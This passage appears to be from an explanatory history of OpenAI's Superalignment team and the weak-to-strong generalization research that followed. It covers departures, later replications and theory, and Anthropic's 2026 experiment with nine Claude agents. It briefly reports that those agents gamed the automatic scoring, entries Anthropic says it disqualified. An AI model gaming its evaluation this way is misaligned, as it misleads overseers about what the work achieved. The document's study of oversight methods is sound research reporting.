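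Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political influence to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the team's compute problems got worse after the crisis. One disagreed, saying the problems had been there from the start.

These accounts are compatible if the team was short of compute from the beginning and then lost the one person who could do something about it. They still differ on when the shortage began, which matters because the crisis may have caused a shortage that began in November, whereas a shortage from July would mean OpenAI was already turning the team down while its chief scientist sat on the board and led the team. One source against five is weak evidence, but that source's version is more damaging to the pledge.

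### Dismissals and resignations in spring 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. They were the first of the weak-to-strong paper's authors to leave. Aschenbrenner had also contributed to the July 2023 announcement.

Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had earlier received a warning for sending the board a memo about OpenAI's poor security, and that the company cited this memo when it fired him. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his departure. Nothing in his account concerns the team's compute. Without seeing the document, outsiders can't tell whether it contained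 anything sensitive.

Sutskever announced in mid-May that he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote that he was confident the company would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). This is hard to reconcile with his sworn account of why he had wanted Altman gone. He may have changed his mind or just wanted to leave politely.

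Leike resigned within days and was much more critical. On 17 May, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI.

He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months. It had sometimes struggled for compute, he said, and getting the research done had become harder and harder.

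Leike's complaint was weaker than what Kahn's sources said, but he made it under his own name. In these posts he wrote that the team was "sometimes" struggling for compute, and he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge. By "the past few months" he may have meant the period after the board crisis, which would fit what most of the sources said. He was best placed to know what the team had asked for and what it got, and he criticized the company while its restrictive exit terms were still in force or only just being changed. His posts are therefore the best public evidence that compute was a constraint on the team, though he didn't say in them how large the shortfall was.

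His other complaint, that the leadership put products first, matters just as much to the plan. If he was right, a larger compute budget would have helped the team only until the next product needed the same processors.

On the same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold its work into the company's wider research. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other parts of the company.

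Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post on X, thanking him for everything he had done for OpenAI. They wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model", and called for a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, very strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn reads this as a shift towards testing the models OpenAI was building and away from theoretical work on making future, more powerful ones safe. The passages he quotes don't mention the 20%.

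Their position has some merit. They wrote that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", as Leike had argued for years, and a safety team that studies real models is less likely to waste time on problems that never arise. But the Superalignment team was already experimenting on current models. Testing each new model before release also doesn't solve the problem the team was working on, because testing only works if the testers can recognize a bad answer.

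### Departures up to August 2024

Kahn counted at least six safety researchers besides Leike and Sutskever, from several teams, who had left OpenAI in the months before his report. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024 and said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate in late August that nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had left, leaving only about 16. Besides Sutskever and Leike, those who had left included the cofounder John Schulman and three co-authors of the weak-to-strong paper, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, Schulman and Wu were also the three people who had written OpenAI's August 2022 statement of its plan to automate alignment research.

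Kokotajlo's figures are rough and cover a wider group than the Superalignment team. They are one critic's count, made about four months after he left. He said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company focused more on products. But he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, and some people may have left for ordinary ones, such as a better offer.

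He also described a chilling effect on people who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over decisions about what was appropriate to publish. This would have been a serious problem for the Superalignment programme, which planned to share its results broadly and needed to convince outside researchers.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk, and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. Goldman adds that some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought that the safety community exaggerated the danger to humanity and that AGI was decades away. On their view, moving people from this research to other work would be reasonable. OpenAI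 couldn't easily make that argument after the warnings in its July 2023 announcement.

Some of the research continued. Kokotajlo said he had friends still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some people from the dissolved team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. They no longer had their own team with a deadline and a publicly promised share of the company's compute.

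### Where the authors of the weak-to-strong paper went

The December 2023 paper had twelve authors. At least seven of them had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024.

| Author | Departure from OpenAI | Later employer |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024, reportedly dismissed | Situational Awareness, an investment firm he founded |
| Pavel Izmailov | April 2024, reportedly dismissed | Anthropic and New York University |
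| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024, resigned | Safe Superintelligence, an AI company he cofounded |
| Jan Leike | May 2024, resigned | Anthropic |
| Collin Burns | by August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | by August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | by August 2024 | – |
| Bowen Baker, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar | not among the departures Goldman lists | – |

Baker and Gao were still publishing safety research from OpenAI in 2025, so the company kept some of the people who had worked on the method. But it had lost Burns, who had proposed the idea, and the two leaders who had made it part of a larger plan.

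Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gained the most from the break-up. On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after his posts about OpenAI, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the Superalignment mission. He said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

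## Later tests of whether weak supervision is enough, 2024 to 2026

After December 2023, much of the work on weak-to-strong generalization was done outside OpenAI. The company had released its code but not the GPT-4 models or the ChatGPT preference data, so outside researchers had to apply the method to other models and data. Their work therefore also tested whether the effect was specific to OpenAI's models.

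OpenAI paid for some of this work. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes a $10 million program, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for technical research on aligning superhuman AI. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment. Burns and colleagues had planned more than $2 million in prizes, but that money went into the grants.

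About 2,700 people applied to OpenAI's $10 million grant programme and 50 got funding, according to *Research Highlight*, a profile from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. If OpenAI spent the full amount, the average grant was $200,000. The institute's Zhiyuan Li and Princeton's Sanjeev Arora won a grant for weak-to-strong generalization in April 2024. Chien-Ju Ho of Washington University in St. Louis received $133,000 to study weak human supervision, according to the university's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models*. The programme also covered interpretability, scalable oversight, honesty and several other subjects, so only part of the money went to weak-to-strong research.

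### Replications on open models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that works on openly available language models, ran one of the closest replications. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. The researchers used the 22 language datasets from the December paper and three others. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor, so PGR was above zero.

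The basic effect therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. The 2023 improvements were harder to reproduce. The auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for sticking to its own answers, beat plain finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, it would do that well by chance only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also account for the size of each difference gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence, so the losses on the other five datasets must have been fairly large.

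EleutherAI's other ideas did no better:

- Letting the trained student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent gain, even after two rounds.
- Training only on examples where the student was unsure wasn't convincingly better than plain finetuning.
- Using simple classifiers on the student's internal activations to find and drop suspicious labels, or to replace the labels altogether, mostly made results worse.

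These results don't refute the 80% PGR that Burns and colleagues reported for the confidence loss, because that figure came from a much larger student. The loss also had little effect in the December experiments on models of the size EleutherAI used.

EleutherAI suggested that plain finetuning may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. If so, the remaining gap comes from what the strong ceiling learned from correct labels, which no elicitation method can recover. This would support the plan's argument that weak labels are enough to elicit knowledge, but limit how much the plan can get from them. EleutherAI also noted that results varied so much between datasets that checking whether a model had generalized as intended would require a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

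*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested more combinations, with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the December tasks. According to the paper, a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% and end up at 75% because the two models know different things. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 88% of questions, which leaves room for the student to improve on both. That figure falls to 70% if the student knows only what the teacher knows.

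The method's success therefore depends on how different the supervisor and student are, as well as on the gap in their abilities. A superhuman model would have much knowledge that people lack, but it might also share some of the blind spots it is supposed to correct.

The effect also appears in tasks that take many steps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained strong models on weaker models' attempts at WebShop, a simulated online shop, and AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. The students consistently earned more reward than their supervisors. When the researchers arranged the attempts in a tree and searched it for the best combination of steps, the student also beat a copy trained by ordinary supervised finetuning, by 11.6% and 11.7%. This is encouraging for automated research, which would also take many steps. But the search needs an automatic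 score for each attempt, which both environments provide and most alignment research lacks.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

These experiments don't explain why a student trained to match its supervisor ends up outperforming it. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

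Their theorem covers regression, where the answer is a number. Write $f^*$ for the correct answers, $f_w$ for the weak supervisor's and $f_{sw}$ for the student's after training on the supervisor's labels. Let $d(f,g)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. Then

$$d(f_{sw}, f^*) \le d(f_w, f^*) - d(f_{sw}, f_w).$$

The left side is the student's error, and the right side is the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between student and supervisor, which the researchers call the misfit.

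Suppose three programs contain one, two and three copies of the same flaw, and each copy adds 2 to the true severity. The supervisor scores the programs 6, 4 and 7. The student can count the copies, but it has to learn how many points to give each one. A value of 2.5 points per copy best fits the supervisor's scores.

| Copies of the flaw | True severity | Supervisor's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
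| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |

The supervisor's average squared error is $(16 + 0 + 1)/3 \approx 5.67$, and the misfit is $(12.25 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 4.5$. By the theorem, the student's error is at most $5.67 - 4.5 = 1.17$, and here it equals that bound. The student is much better on average but worse on the second and third programs, so even a large guaranteed gain on average does not ensure that any particular answer is better.

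The proof treats each set of answers as a point in space. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which rearranges to the inequality above.

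The most important condition is that the truth is among the answers the student can reach. Suppose instead that the supervisor was right and the true severities are 6, 4 and 7. The student still learns 2.5, 5 and 7.5 and disagrees by 4.5, but all of that disagreement is error. Charikar and colleagues saw the same reversal when they swapped the strong and weak models in their simulations, where the student's disagreement then measured how much worse it was than its supervisor.

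The guaranteed gain is also zero if the student can match the supervisor perfectly, because there is then no misfit. This is consistent with the December test, in which the gain nearly disappeared when the researchers included the supervisor's verdict in every question.

Another condition is that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. This holds if training changes only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, but generally not if it changes the whole network. The relationship still held in simulations with three kinds of nonconvex student. Real training also uses a limited number of examples, which adds an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of that number, so halving the term takes 16 times as much data.

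In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss that Burns and colleagues used. For nonconvex students, they proved a similar result for weighted averages of several strong models, with an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

This is attractive for the plan because people can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers. If the conditions held, people could calculate a minimum improvement even on superhuman work. But the main condition is a mathematical form of the plan's assumption that the model already has the right concept, and people can't verify this assumption without correct answers.

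The error terms were also large in practice. Charikar and colleagues finetuned models to predict properties of molecules, such as solubility, and used the inequality to choose among eight weak supervisors. They chose the best one on two of the three datasets, but on the third they chose the one whose student ranked fourth. For some supervisors, the bound on the student's error was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. This method also requires the supervisor's true error, which people wouldn't know for superhuman work.

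### Which mistakes the student inherits

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gave a different explanation that applies directly to classification. In one example, the supervisor labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and gives no label otherwise. A student that only weighs individual words can match these labels perfectly by copying the two rules, and it learns nothing about other texts. A student with a good representation of meaning can correct some of the wrong labels and also classify texts that contain neither word.

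Their proof requires that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. If the student usually treats neighbours alike, copying one wrong label would make it wrong on many correctly labelled examples, so it fits the labels better overall by not copying the mistake. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this result and finds that the student learns most from examples that contain both a pattern the weak model recognizes and a harder one that only the strong model can use.

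A student can therefore correct reviewers' isolated oversights more easily than a complete blind spot. If reviewers miss every program with a certain kind of backdoor, the nearest neighbours of a missed program are probably other missed programs. Lang and colleagues showed how to check their condition on a finite dataset, but the check also requires correct answers to separate right labels from wrong ones.

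A supervisor's accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. In the example with the three programs, another supervisor might score them 3, 6 and 9. Its average squared error is $(1 + 4 + 9)/3 \approx 4.67$, so it is more accurate than the supervisor whose error was 5.67. But the student can copy it exactly by giving each flaw 3 points, so the student's error is also 4.67 instead of 1.17. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point into a theory of how to choose weak supervisors. The choice depends on the part of the supervisor's error that the student still has after training. In general, people can't determine that part from the supervisor's errors or from how often several supervisors agree on unlabelled data.

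This weakens the case for simply adding scalable oversight to weak-to-strong training. If AI assistance raises reviewers' accuracy from 85% to 92% by removing mistakes the student would have ignored anyway, the student may gain almost nothing.

Other theoretical work has found that a student can outperform its supervisor without better knowledge to elicit. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and student that fit the same kind of linear model. The student sees only a limited number of the teacher's labels, so it can't reproduce the teacher exactly, and this bottleneck can filter out some of the teacher's errors. The number of labels still matters when the student is a larger model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that weak-to-strong generalization can occur in a student that starts from random parameters and learns from a simpler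 model's labels.

A positive PGR is therefore weaker evidence for the elicitation argument than it seemed in 2023. Some of the gain may come from averaging out the weak supervisor's mistakes, which would happen even if the student knew nothing about the subject.

### Pretraining and imitation

Burns and colleagues had worried that their student models might have been recalling human answers from pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of checkpoints, or copies of a model saved during pretraining. It concludes that pretraining is necessary for weak-to-strong generalization and that the effect emerges fairly suddenly partway through. This supports the plan's assumption for language models, although the small mathematical models above show that pretraining isn't necessary for every learner. The worry about recall remains, because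 a checkpoint trained on more text has also been trained on more human answers.

Their other main worry was that a superhuman model would be good at imitating human mistakes. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) measured how often students agreed with their weak supervisors. With plain finetuning, agreement fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 as the students got larger. The confidence loss reduced it further. This matches the 2023 result, but the supervisors were again models rather than people.

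Copying is a serious problem in mathematics, where students overfit to their supervisors' wrong solutions. Removing the wrong solutions leaves data that is too easy, because weak supervisors mostly fail on hard problems. This resembles the 2023 chess result, in which training only on easy puzzles didn't help with the hardest ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that a two-stage method for improving both the labels and the questions raised PGR substantially on two mathematical benchmarks, to as much as 100% on some models.

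Two other papers propose ways to choose which weak labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model's own answer where that model seems to know it, and the weak label elsewhere. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct labels to train a network that predicts, from the weak teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is right. The method keeps only the labels predicted to be right. Repeating this over several generations of students worked better than going directly from the weakest model to the strongest.

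This is better evidence for bootstrapping than the December experiments, because the method works on ordinary language-model training and improves as the students get larger. But it needs correct labels to start with. It also relies on reading the weak supervisor's activations, which researchers can't do when the supervisor is a person, so they could use it only from the second link of the chain onwards.

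### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Later work also tested weak supervision on longer reasoning. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to study two methods. One trains the strong model directly on weak solutions, and the other has the strong model improve those solutions first. The paper found that neither makes full use of the data.

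By 2026, companies were training reasoning models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers began to transfer what a small model learns in this process, instead of its answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the small model before and after reinforcement learning. For a piece of text $y$ that the large model writes in response to $x$, the reward is

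$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the small model's probabilities before the training and $\pi_T$ gives them afterwards. If training raised the probability of a reasoning step from 10% to 20%, the large model gets a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for taking that step. If training halved the probability, the reward is −0.69. The large model can therefore learn which way to change without copying a less capable model's answers.

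The large model can still learn only the improvements that the small model made. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) therefore trains the large model on whether its own answers are correct and uses the small model's changes only to adjust the size of each update. *Allspark* (2026) leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small teacher once to guide it.

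These methods could make capable reasoning models cheaper to train. They are weaker evidence for the Superalignment plan because the models ultimately learn from problems that a program can check. If nobody can tell whether a piece of research is sound, there is nothing to train the small model on.

Reward models are closer to what the plan needs, and the later results for them are mixed. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained weak supervisors and strong students on people's preferences in one domain, then tested them under a different set of preferences. The student's advantage over its supervisor on familiar data didn't reliably carry over to the new preferences. This is a problem for the plan because its reward model has to judge work unlike anything people have labelled. Before giving the problem to AI agents in 2026, Anthropic also found that most standard methods reached a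 PGR of only about 0.2 on chat preferences, mathematics and code.

Using several supervisors may help with unfamiliar data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method in which the student learns how much weight to give each weak model. The student usually gave the most weight to the best one without being told which that was. This suggests that a strong model could tell better reviewers from worse ones, but not that it could correct a mistake they all make.

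### Training without weak labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* whether a strong model needs weak labels at all. Burns and Leike, who were both at Anthropic by then, were co-authors. The group reasoned that if the model already has the relevant concept, people might be able to ignore the weak supervisor and have the model label its own training data.

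Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that make sense together. It gives each set of labelled examples $D$ a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

Each term in the sum measures how well the model can predict one label $y_i$ from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem that are both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. If the model gives each of four labels a 90% chance based on the others, the sum is about −0.42. At 50% each, the sum is about −2.77, so the first set scores higher.

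Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels and searches from there. At each step it picks an example, asks the model to label it in light of the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score goes up, and early in the search it sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with its first guesses. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

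The count of contradictions is meant to stop a model from making its labels perfectly predictable by marking everything as true. Without the count, this happened almost every time on one of the datasets.

Wen and colleagues finetuned Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with copies that learned from other sources. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
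|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1 | – | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | – | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | – | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | – | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The last two rows are also among the few tests with real people as the weak supervisors. When choosing between replies, the model did better with its own labels than with those of human annotators. Models are far better than people at the blog task. Five annotators got 60% right on the test examples, and their labels on the training examples were only 53.8% accurate. Prompting the model with those labels didn't bring out its full ability, but prompting it with its own labels almost did. Both results support the view that a model can know more than its supervisors and that their labels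 can limit its performance, which weakens the case for using weak labels to bring out that knowledge.

The researchers also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, on 5,000 comparisons that the base model had labelled itself. They then used it to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on Anthropic's own high-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

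This tests the plan's assumption that elicited concepts survive optimization, which Burns and colleagues had left for future work. The reward model held up well enough to produce a competitive assistant. But another Anthropic reward model, the one for Claude 4 Opus, produced the scores. If the assistant learned to exploit a weakness that both reward models share, the scores wouldn't show it. Human labels also still did better in mathematics and code, which are closer to the work an automated researcher would mostly do.

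### When the most coherent concept is the wrong one

Unsupervised elicitation can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who likes poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference, and its labels were no better than guesses. Nobody could have done better without knowing it, but the example shows that weak labels are useful because even poor ones indicate which concept people have in mind.

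In another test, the researchers made labels that were as accurate as the method's but had random mistakes, and models learned less from them. The researchers suspect that the method's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the method works well when that understanding is right but cannot correct it when it is wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this with a proof that such self-training succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generates the data well.

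A model's most coherent concept might be what people believe, or what sounds confident, instead of what is true. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this, along with methods that train on easy examples to get good results on hard ones. Its datasets have features that stand out more than the truth does, very uneven numbers of true and false answers, or questions that the model can't answer. All the methods tested did worse when another feature stood out more. Some also did worse with the uneven numbers, and they were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some of the misleading features but didn't solve the problem.

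Earlier tests may therefore have been too optimistic, because they used tidy datasets in which the truth was the easiest pattern to find. This weakens the plan's assumption that the concepts people care about will be natural for the model to use. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), among other work, also provides evidence that students may behave differently in areas their supervisor knows nothing about. In real use, either kind of failure could go unnoticed.

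## AI agents set to work on the weak-to-strong problem at Anthropic, 2026

In April 2026 a group at Anthropic had automated researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI's plan had treated as a way to align such a researcher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine AI agents that spent five days looking for better ways to train a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. Two of the paper's five authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also co-written the December 2023 paper, and Jiaxin Wen had led the 2025 work on unsupervised elicitation.

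Anthropic's researchers chose this problem because, unlike most alignment research, it is outcome-gradable, meaning that a program can score any proposed solution against known answers. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling that a method closes.

The group also hoped that the agents' discoveries would eventually help with research that is harder to score. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, explains that if the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects, people could use it to train the agents themselves on tasks without an answer key, such as planning a research project.

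### Nine agents and an automatic score

The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion. Both are openly available and small enough that a finetuning run took less than two hours. The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and judging whether a program solves a coding problem. Each task had two sets of test questions, one similar to the training questions and one less familiar. For code, the second set contained harder problems.

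Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One trained the student on all the weak labels, and another trained it only on the confident ones. The third was unsupervised elicitation, and the fourth trained the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. On chat preferences, the best method reached a PGR of 0.23. This is consistent with the poor 2023 result on reward modelling, which is essentially the same task.

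Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's commercial models, then took over. They worked only on chat preferences, and the researchers saved mathematics and coding for later tests. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, tools to train models, and the code for the methods the humans had tuned. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their workspaces did not contain the correct test labels. The agents had no set procedure, so they proposed ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next.

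After 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97, meaning that a student trained without correct labels did almost as well as a copy trained with them. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | Main idea | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Look for a direction in the student's activations that separates better from worse replies, then adjust the student until it makes the same choice when the two replies swap places | 0.93 |
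| EM posterior | Estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong and correct it accordingly | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keep the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's own representation of the text | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Train first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Trust the examples the student visibly learns from and soften the labels of the rest | 0.62 |

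The first method is surprising because rewarding consistency brought no significant gain in the 2023 experiments. However, that test used reworded questions, and the agents combined consistency with several other techniques. Although Wen and colleagues call overlap density "alien", it resembles earlier theoretical work on how a student can correct a wrong label when similar examples are labeled correctly.

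### How the EM posterior method corrects weak labels

EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure for estimating something hidden, in this case the correct answers. For each pair of replies, A and B, the method works like this:

1. Ask the strong model which reply is better before finetuning it. Use several prompts and put the replies in both orders. Three prompts and two orders give six readings. Their average is the strong model's initial opinion, and their spread shows how stable that opinion is.
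2. Estimate how reliable the weak supervisor is on comparisons of this kind. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, on the strength and stability of the strong model's opinion, and on whether the two agree. The method picks the error rates that best explain the weak labels, so it needs no correct answers.
3. Combine the two opinions into a probability that A is better.
4. Finetune the strong model on these probabilities instead of on the weak labels.
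5. Use the finetuned model's answers to estimate the supervisor's reliability again, recompute the probabilities, and repeat. The agents' version does two rounds.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Let $p$ be the strong model's initial probability that A is better and $r$ the chance that the supervisor is right on this kind of comparison. (The full method allows different error rates depending on which reply is really better.) If the supervisor chose B, then

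$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}.$$

Suppose the strong model gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the weak supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the combined probability of A is $0.32/(0.32 + 0.12) \approx 0.73$, so the student learns that A is probably better. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the probability of A is about 0.17, and the student follows the supervisor's label.

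The auxiliary confidence loss of 2023 also let the student keep its own answers, but it gave them the same weight on every question, while the EM method sets the weight for each question. The EM method shares a weakness with unsupervised elicitation, because its estimate of the supervisor's reliability depends partly on the strong model's own answers. If the strong model assigns high confidence to replies that merely sound good, the method will rate a supervisor who disagrees as unreliable.

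### Why varied starting directions helped

In the main run, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine started without suggestions. It improved more slowly and ended with a lower score, though still almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic.

The second team's problem was that its members quickly settled on the same few ideas, mainly self-training, in which the student learns from its own answers. To measure this, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the entropy of the agents' spread across them. The entropy is zero if all nine agents are working on the same family and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits if each is working on a different one. Entropy collapsed quickly in the team without suggestions and held up in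 the other. Nine copies of one model with the same instructions may start with similar ideas, and a shared forum can then draw them to whatever is already working.

In preliminary runs, agents did worse with more detailed guidance. Those given a fixed sequence of steps rushed from plan to full experiment, while those without one first ran a small test of what their idea depended on. Writing a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, because the agents committed to ideas that sounded principled, many of which failed in practice.

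Anthropic suggests that running many quick experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work. This is plausible when each experiment takes two hours and produces a score. The evidence that varied starting points help is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because it comes from only one team of nine agents in each condition.

### How much the 0.97 shows

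The comparison with people favors the agents. Two researchers working eight-hour days for a week would have put in 112 hours, and they spent them tuning existing methods. The agents had 800 hours, started from the humans' code and were free to invent new methods. The result shows that agents can make fast and fairly cheap progress on this problem, but not how far two people would have got with the same freedom and seven times the hours.

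The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they wanted, so the test questions became part of the development process and some of the final score is probably luck. If the measured PGR of a method varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 100 equally good attempts would come out about 0.10 too high on average. Luck of that size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, though it could explain the last few points. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions made a difference only when the limit was very strict, such as ten across hundreds of hours. Agents also gamed the scoring in ways none of the authors had foreseen, though Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries.

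The bigger difficulty for the Superalignment plan is that every score was measured against correct answers, which people wouldn't have for superhuman work. How well the methods transfer to new tasks therefore matters more than the score of 0.97.

Wen and colleagues moved two of the agents' methods from chat preferences to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied heavily on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code. Anyone who had seen only its chat and mathematics results would have expected it to work on code too.

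The researchers also tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data. It improved accuracy by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the EM method, which had scored 0.78. The researchers apparently did not test the highest-scoring method on Sonnet 4.

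The formula above helps to explain the failure. Wen and colleagues found that the base model had only slight preferences between the replies in the production data. If the model gives reply A a 52% chance and a supervisor who is right 60% of the time picks B, the method gives A a 42% chance. The weak label alone would have given 40%, so the correction adds almost nothing. The researchers suspect that they asked the model in the wrong way, since they had it answer A or B immediately, without reasoning first. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That is a strong verdict on one trial of one method, but the report contains no case in which an agent's discovery improved a production model.

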